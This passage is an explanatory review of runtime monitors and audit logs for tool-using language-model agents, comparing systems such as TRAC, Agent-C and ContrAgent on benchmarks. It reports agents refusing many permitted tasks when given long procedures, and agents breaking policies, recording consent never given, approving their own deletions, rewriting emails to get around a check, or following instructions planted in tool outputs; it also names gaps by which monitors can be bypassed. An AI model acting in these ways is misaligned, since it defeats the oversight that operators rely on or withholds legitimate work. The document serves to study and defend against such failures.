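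Violation rates fell in all three environments, and each pairing of model and environment improved under at least one of the three methods. Task reward did not fall significantly. The paper reports that the size of the improvement varied by model and environment, but it shows the rates and rewards only in charts, without the numbers. The researchers deliberately chose models that still broke rules fairly often, so a stronger model may have less to gain.

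The best result for each pairing overstates what a company would get, because the company has to choose a method before it knows which will work best. Even if none of the three methods had any effect, at least one would fall below the baseline by chance in 75% of pairings. If all three were equally good, the best measured result would look better than the true one by about 0.85 standard errors on average. Choosing the method on half of the runs and measuring it on the other half would remove this bias. The rates fell consistently enough that chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the paper gives no basis for recommending one method in general.

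The finding about reward also does not rule out a moderate loss. Rewards were scaled from 0 to 1. If their standard deviation across runs were 0.3, the difference between two averages of 40 runs would have a margin of error of about 0.13. A method that reduced the average reward by 0.1 could then appear harmless.

### How much did the forecast contribute?

The experiment has no control that intervenes at every step without predicting anything, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the forecast. In IPC-Trucks, for example, the rules only forbid things, and the residual formula of a rule that is still open is usually the rule itself, so the added prompt usually repeats that rule under the words "VERY IMPORTANT". A company could add such a reminder at every step with almost no extra computation, whereas even five rollouts of three steps take 15 extra model calls each time.

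Timing clearly matters for switching. The copy doesn't know the task, so if the monitor switched to it at every step, it would deliver packages only by accident. For the other two methods, a useful control would be to intervene just as often but at random steps. If that reduced violations by the same amount, the company could do without the rollouts.

### Checking an action before it runs

For safety rules, a monitor can often do without a forecast if it receives each action before the action takes effect. Suppose R1 is undecided and the agent proposes to book the shipment:

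1. The labeller labels the proposal as if it had already happened, which gives {ship}.
2. The monitor progresses a copy of the residual formula with this label. The result is ⊥.
3. The monitor discards the copy, refuses the booking and tells the agent to pay first.

If the result is anything other than ⊥, the action runs and the monitor keeps the new formula. This takes one labelling call per proposal and no rollouts. Some labels depend on the action's outcome. For example, a proposed payment may fail, so the monitor can treat "pay" as false until the payment service confirms it.

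With correct labels, this check would have prevented every violation of the 15 IPC-Trucks rules, whereas TRAC-P+I only made violations less frequent. An agent in IPC-Trucks can always find a permitted action, such as driving the truck somewhere.

ScienceWorld is different because two of its rules can conflict. One requires the agent to go through a door in the step after opening it, and the other forbids the agent from entering the greenhouse. If the agent opens the greenhouse door, going through breaks the second rule and doing anything else breaks the first. Opening the door does not itself break either rule, so a monitor that checks each rule separately will allow it.

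A forecast that started from the proposed action would detect the trap, because every continuation after the door opens contains a violation. The published algorithm makes its estimate before the action is known, so the estimate reflects only how often the rollouts open that door. A monitor could also test whether any continuation satisfies both rules together. This test gives an exact answer without sampling if the labels identify which room the door leads to.

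Forecasting is most useful when the environment, rather than the rules, creates the trap, as with the payment that takes three steps. The rules don't include how long a payment takes, but rollouts can show it if they reproduce the payment process.

### Agent-C

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks tool calls while the model is still generating them. Its authors, at the University of Illinois, designed a small rule language for this. In it, R1 becomes

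Before(ship(order = x), True, pay(order = y), x == y)

Every call that ships order x needs an earlier call that pays for the same order. The second argument can restrict the rule to certain calls, which suits R3, "No large transfer before a human approves":

Before(transfer(id = x, amount = a), a > 10000, approve(id = y), x == y)

Because the rule names the transfer, an approval for one transfer no longer covers another. Other rule forms require a later call or a sequence of two calls. Others require a condition to hold for all calls to a tool, or for at least one. The language has no "next" operator, so it can't express the ScienceWorld rule about going through a door at the next step.

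Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of a tool's database. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The store's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the PayPal refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, a query to the order database revealed the mismatch, so the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a human.

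To check a proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including that call, into first-order logic. It passes the result to Z3, an SMT solver, which determines whether a formula about numbers, strings and other data can be made true. Agent-C accepts the call only if the solver finds that some continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules. TRAC lacks this test, so it can miss conflicts between rules. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C rejects the call, so timeouts may reduce task success but don't allow violations.

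How Agent-C handles a rejected tool call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C deletes the rejected text back to the tool's name and generates a new call from there. It can also delete and regenerate a single argument that has the wrong type. With a closed model, it has to send the whole prompt again. If the attempts run out, the agent receives an error message instead of a tool result. Xiao and colleagues' statement that Agent-C relies on token-level control of the model applies only to the open-weight version.

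Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks with backtracking and 37% when the prompt was sent again. Backtracking also discarded fewer tokens per model call, about 18 compared with 257. The model followed the policy in every run with both methods.

### What 100% conformance means

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The table gives the share of runs that followed the policy and the share that both followed it and completed the task. DynaGuard is a language model that checks the agent's output against a policy written in English.

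| Model | Guard | Retail: followed policy | Retail: also completed task | Airline: followed policy | Airline: also completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
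| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Across both sets of tasks, success rose by about three percentage points for each of the two closed models. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives averages that match these figures (66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), while the abstract of the full paper gives higher averages (71.8% to 75.2%).

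These gains don't show that the agents finished more tasks, because a task counts as a success only if the agent also followed the policy. Preventing violations can therefore raise the score by itself. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the retail policy in 7% of runs, and some of those runs may have completed the task, so its completion rate regardless of policy was between 76.5% and 83.5%. Agent-C's 80.5% could be a small gain or a small loss in completed tasks. Much of Qwen3-32B's large improvement on retail tasks may also come from preventing violations.

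A soundness theorem guarantees that a compliant trace stays compliant after every call that Agent-C accepts. If the researchers measured conformance with the same formulas that Agent-C enforced, the 100% score mainly confirms that the program works as designed and doesn't test whether the formulas capture the written policy. The paper also reports no harm in 34 additional tasks in which the customer tried to make the agent break the policy. But it counts a run as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so full conformance guarantees a harm count of zero.

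The retail and airline agents sometimes needed the customer's explicit consent, so the researchers added a tool that the agent calls to record it. If the agent records consent that the customer never gave, the trace satisfies the rule and the run counts as compliant, even though the agent violated the policy. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar gap when their simulated agent granted itself an authority.

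Agent-C gives a weaker guarantee for rules that require a later call. It can block a call that would make such a rule impossible to satisfy, but it can't force the agent to make the required call. If the agent ends the session without making it, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error.

Agent-C added a moderate delay. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

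### Supervision by contracts

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, checks calls with progression, as TRAC does, but it pairs each rule with an assumption about the environment. The assumption and the rule, which serves as the guarantee, form a contract. For R3, the assumption might be that the approval service provides valid information, and the guarantee would be that the agent makes no large transfer before an approval. If the service fails, ContrAgent attributes the problem to the environment rather than the agent.

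ContrAgent can block a call, replace it with a safe alternative, or refer it to a human. The agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the action it should take first. Refused calls don't count as steps in the trace. ContrAgent can also check a tool's result before the agent receives it, but withholding the result doesn't undo what the tool has done.

ContrAgent can also act on open-ended duties such as R2, "Every invoice is eventually paid". At the end of a session, it lists the duties that are still open and prompts the agent to fulfil them, which requires no forecast.

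The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The agent had to complete the tasks that the procedure permitted and avoid the forbidden action in the rest.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
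| LLM judge on every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With one or two constraints, the prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks, but with ten or more it completed 18%. ContrAgent completed at least 77% in every group. With a weaker version of the model, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's task success still fell, from 90% to 68%.

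A block helps with the task only if the agent responds to it well. In the healthcare domain, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent received the message but didn't try again, though it was allowed to. Elkoussy and Perez found a similar problem with the stricter AgentLTL gate.

The 98% safety figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Without the procedure, the agent handled 32% of the forbidden tasks safely, so ContrAgent must have prevented about 97% of the violations in the rest. But across all models, the contracts caught only about 75% of recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, and only 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover, but that doesn't explain why coverage was so much better in the live test.

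AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in a tool's output to make the agent act for the attacker. In a replay of recorded AgentDojo attacks, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after the block, and a live agent might have tried another route.

ContrAgent would not detect the trap in ScienceWorld. Before use, it tests whether all its contracts can hold together. The two rules pass because an agent can obey both by never opening the greenhouse door. During the run, it checks each contract separately and would let the agent open the door. It would then block every further call, because each one would break one of the two rules.

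### AgentSpec and Sponsio

AgentSpec, which shares three authors with ProbGuard, uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers the check, conditions on the current situation, and an action such as stopping the agent. According to Xiao and colleagues, it has no temporal operators, so to enforce R1, the rule's author would have to make sure that the current situation includes a record of past payments.

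In the Agent-C tests, AgentSpec raised the compliance of the Qwen3 models to between 65% and 86%, and it did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks completed by Qwen3-32B. The Agent-C paper supplied its own AgentSpec rules for this comparison, so some of the remaining violations may reflect how the policy was translated into those rules rather than AgentSpec's limits.

ContrAgent's code began as a version of Sponsio, an open-source program for enforcing contracts on LLM agents. Two of the ContrAgent paper's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, the company behind the program, so the results would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced them.

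### Labels and access

The systems differ in the access they require and in what correct labels guarantee:

| System | Access required | Source of the labels | Guarantee if the labels are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC-P+I | inputs and outputs, plus extra samples from the model | an LLM, a classifier or code | final verdicts are correct, but the agent may still break rules |
| Agent-C, open-weight models | token probabilities and tool calls | tool calls, results and database queries | every accepted call leaves some way to satisfy all the rules |
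| Agent-C, closed models | inputs, outputs and tool calls | the same | the same |
| ContrAgent | tool calls and results | code | no accepted call makes a contract's formula false, but conflicts between contracts can go unnoticed |

TRAC-P+I has the weakest guarantee but covers the widest range of behaviour, because an LLM labeller can interpret free text. Agent-C and ContrAgent rely on structured tool calls, which avoids most labelling errors but means they can't stop an agent from writing something harmful in an otherwise permitted email.

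Agent-C's database queries also depend on the tools' developers supplying the functions that read the data, and on no other process changing the data during the run. If a second program cancels an approval after Agent-C has checked it but before the transfer runs, the transfer still goes through. ContrAgent relies on the agent's software to report every event accurately. If the contracts cover only the shipping tool but the purchasing agent can also reach the supplier's website through a browser, the agent can book an unpaid shipment there without triggering a check.

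## What happens when such monitors are run on recorded agent logs?

An outside auditor usually receives only an agent's stored logs and cannot access the running agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues tested how much a temporal monitor can detect from such logs by replaying recorded runs from three public benchmarks, without running an agent or a language model.

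AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, covers banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. The main results use its recorded runs of GPT-4o without a defence. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge, the third benchmark, contains records labelled safe or unsafe.

### Five rules about approval

Each of the study's five rules requires an approval before a risky kind of action. The five kinds are deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device. The rule for deletion is

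□∀a: (delete(a) → ◆approved(a))

where ◆φ, "once φ", is true if φ is true now or was true at an earlier step. The money rule resembles R3, "No large transfer before a human approves", but has no minimum amount.

A program labels each tool call by searching the tool's name for keywords such as "delete", "transfer" or "confirm". In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the entry. The program labels the third call as an approval, even though the agent itself made the call, so the monitor reports nothing. Every STAC chain is an attack, so the monitor missed one here.

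### Metric first-order temporal logic

Kekatos and colleagues wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which extends LTL by adding arguments to propositions and time windows to operators. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes each event as a small database that a formula can query. For example, withdraw(u, a) is true if user u withdraws the amount a. The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ ("there is") range over values such as u and a. A time window can have both a lower and an upper limit, so ◇[a,b] φ means that φ will be true at some point between a and b time units from now. ◆ can have a window too. MonPoly, the monitor in the replay study, can also compute sums and averages over several events, so it could enforce a limit on daily totals, which R3 lacks.

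With a time window, the same action can be allowed or forbidden depending on the clock. One rule in the study allows an agent to export data only if it received consent within the previous 24 hours:

□∀o: (export(o) → ◆[0,24] consent(o))

On a log with consent at hour 0, MonPoly correctly allowed an export at hour 12 and flagged one at hour 48 as a violation. After new consent at hour 50, it correctly allowed an export at hour 60. The researchers wrote this log themselves because none of the three benchmarks records event times.

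MonPoly requires a time limit on every future operator except an "always" at the front of the formula, and events must arrive in order, according to *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017). It would reject R2, "Every invoice is eventually paid", but accept a version with a 30-day limit. Like EAGLE, it would then report a missed deadline only at the first event after the limit. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) adds that users may struggle to see why MonPoly rejected a formula. The five approval rules avoid these problems because they refer only to past events.

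### What the monitor flagged

| Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

Across the 22 models with recorded AgentDojo runs, the monitor flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

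On STAC, three monitors flagged the same 347 chains: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a computer-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluated the formula correctly, but not that the rules or labels were right, because all three read the same labels.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the monitor raised a flag before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it flagged only the harmful call, which is still early enough if the monitor can block it. Some of the early flags may concern a legitimate payment or email, because the agent also works on the user's own task during an attacked run.

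Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low R-Judge result to the benchmark, where most unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, rather than a suspicious pattern of actions. They expect other rule-based checkers to do no better. Of the 115 records that the five rules flagged, 71 (62%) were unsafe. Since 53% of all the records are unsafe, a flag is only weak evidence that a record is unsafe.

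### How often a flag is right

Because most real runs are harmless, a monitor with a 70% detection rate and a 29% false alarm rate would mostly flag harmless runs. If one run in 100 is harmful and a company audits 10,000 runs, the monitor flags about 70 of the 100 harmful runs and about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 42 is correct.

This figure is uncertain because it depends on only 123 harmless runs. At the ends of the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate, 22.0% and 37.8%, one flag in 32 or one in 54 would be right. The results also differ between settings:

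| Setting | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flags that are right if 1 run in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1 in 82 |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% | 1 in 25 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1 in 68 |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% | 1 in 35 |

Banking has the highest detection rate but the least informative flags. The rules flag almost every run in which the agent moves money, which is a banking agent's job, so a flagged run is hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. An auditor picking banking runs at random would find one harmful run per 100 on average.

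Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules are suitable for choosing which runs a person should read, but not for blocking actions. In the example, a reviewer would read about 30% of the runs and find 70% of the harmful ones. For half of the flagged runs to be harmful at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 29% to about 0.7%.

### Why history played so little part

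The five rules are supposed to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones, but the logs contain almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and in 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. If "approved" is false at every step, then ◆approved(a) is always false as well, and the deletion rule reduces to

□∀a: ¬delete(a)

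or "never delete anything". This rule needs no memory, and a filter that searches each tool name for "delete" would give the same verdicts. The detection rates on AgentDojo and STAC therefore mostly measure how many attacks use one of the five kinds of action. Nearly all the STAC chains that the monitor missed end in some other kind, such as a change to a calendar.

Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user never gets a chance to approve what the agent proposes. A better log format would therefore not have recorded any approvals. STAC runs have between two and three user messages on average. A search for words of permission finds some in up to 70 chains, but the permission comes before the harmful step in only three.

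Some agent logs do include user approvals. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the Agent-C researchers used, the customer writes about seven messages per run, and the agent must get confirmation before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs and found clear permission before a change in 52.5% of them. They couldn't measure attack detection on these runs because τ-bench has no labelled attacks.

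Recorded approvals alone would probably not remove the false alarms, judging by the τ-bench figures. The agent changed something in 88.7% of the runs, so in about 36% it made a change without any permission that the search recognised. A monitor with the same labels would flag all of these runs, though some are probably real violations and in others the customer may have agreed in words that the search did not cover.

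### Rules about where data came from

Although the logs lack approvals, many of them show where the agent got its data, and this made a rule that really depends on history possible. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, it pays a supplier whose account number also appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. The tool calls are the same, so a filter on tool names can't tell the runs apart. This rule can:

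□∀p: (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))

Here known_payee(p) is true if the account data lists p as the recipient or sender of an earlier payment. A similar rule for office work flags an email only if the recipient has not appeared in a contact field, such as the list of participants in a meeting. The table compares each rule with the approval rule it replaces:

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
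|---|---|---|
| Banking: transfer without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office work: data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

The improvement amounts to only seven harmless runs. For a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues pooled the runs of all the models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 office runs. Neither rule added any, and the paper reports this as highly significant. But the new rules can only flag runs that the old ones already flagged, so they could not have added false alarms, and a test of the direction of the change is not very informative. The size of the improvement is more useful to know. It was about 11 percentage points in banking and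 3 in office work.

The benefit shrinks further when all five rules run together, because a harmless run that no longer breaks one rule often breaks another. With runs from all four settings pooled, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection hardly changed. At the lower rate, if one run in 100 is harmful, about one flagged run in 36 would be harmful.

The payee rule also flags the first payment to every new supplier. This may be acceptable if the monitor then prompts a manager to confirm the account, a step Kekatos and colleagues recommend for new payees.

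A log also contains text that outsiders wrote, such as emails and web pages. A monitor must not use such text as evidence, for example to establish that a payee is already known.

### Errors in the keywords

The study's first results were wrong because the program counted the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, and "ack" also occurs in "Slack". The program therefore treated 595 calls to tools such as "invite_user_to_slack" as approvals, and each one switched off all later flags in its run.

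A second error had the opposite effect. The keyword "transaction" matched tools that only look up past transactions, so the program counted these lookups as moving money. Before the corrections, the monitor flagged 61.6% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 31.7% of harmless runs. Afterwards, it flagged 70.1% of the attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Adjusting a method after seeing its results can easily improve those results by accident. Here, both corrections follow from what the tools do, and the paper reports the figures from before and after the changes. The labels are still imperfect. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the keywords gave the same label for 47. Using the hand-made labels for these tools raised detection to 79.9%, but also raised the false alarm rate to 43.9%.

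### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format with twelve fields per event. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing agent:

| Fields | What a monitor could then check |
|---|---|
| timestamp | whether the agent paid an invoice within 30 days |
| actor | whether somebody other than the agent gave the approval |
| tool, action, object, recipient | which order the agent shipped, or whom it paid |
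| approval ID | which approval covers which transfer |
| source, trust domain | whether an account number came from the company's own records or from an outsider's message |
| session ID | whether the company knew the payee before this run |
| state before, state after | whether a payment actually went through |

The software that runs the agent has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. Existing benchmarks include the tool and the action, and some also include the object and the recipient.

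The format has no separate field for the amount. R3 needs the amount to recognise a large transfer and to check that the manager approved this amount and not a smaller one. The paper recommends tying each approval to the exact payee and amount, so the amount would have to go into one of the twelve existing fields or a new one. A field for approvals also stays empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo.

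### What an outside auditor needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a human to approve the new version. A log that contains only the sent email lacks the context needed to tell whether the agent complied or got around the check.

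They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains. This is worse than TRAC's "undecided so far", which a later step may resolve. For example, if the log of a transfer doesn't name the payee, no later step will add the name.

It also matters who wrote each record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and that server has no record of one. The email therefore broke the policy, although the agent's log alone might have satisfied an auditor. Similarly, an auditor of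 the purchasing agent should get records of approvals from the approval system, payments from the bank and shipments from the carrier.

An authentic log can still be incomplete. Digital signatures and hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, reveal whether anyone has changed an entry, but not whether the agent failed to log a transfer. To find such gaps, the auditor has to compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as a bank statement.

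Missing records can make either final verdict on R1, "No shipment before payment", wrong. To conclude "satisfied", an auditor needs only one authentic record of a payment before any shipment, provided that no earlier shipment is missing from the log. To conclude "violated", the auditor must know that the payment records for that period are complete, because a missing record could show that payment came first. Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to claims about many actions. One proven violation refutes the claim that an agent always followed a policy, but supporting that claim requires evidence that the records cover every action in the period.

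According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. Keeping such logs need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it runs and writing a protected record of it.

Experts disagree about whether the log should include the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record it, including plans that the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves it out of its log format because reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because contracts may forbid logging it. Monitors for black-box agents don't need it. The format does record who approved an action, when, and what was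 on the approver's screen. An auditor can then check, for example, that a manager was shown the amount, but can't tell whether the manager read it.

Finally, the auditor should be able to run the check again. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) presents the same policy as a program that supervises the agent, as a file that an outsider can run on stored logs with standard software, and as MFOTL formulas. One rule forbids the agent to mention a person again after erasing that person's data. The supervising program and the auditor's file agreed on all 720 test traces. An auditor with the file and the log can therefore check the company's verdict independently, but any mistake in the policy itself would affect both versions.

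The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*), and companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain, except for certain biometric systems, so a company could comply with it and still have a log without enough information to determine whether R3 was followed.
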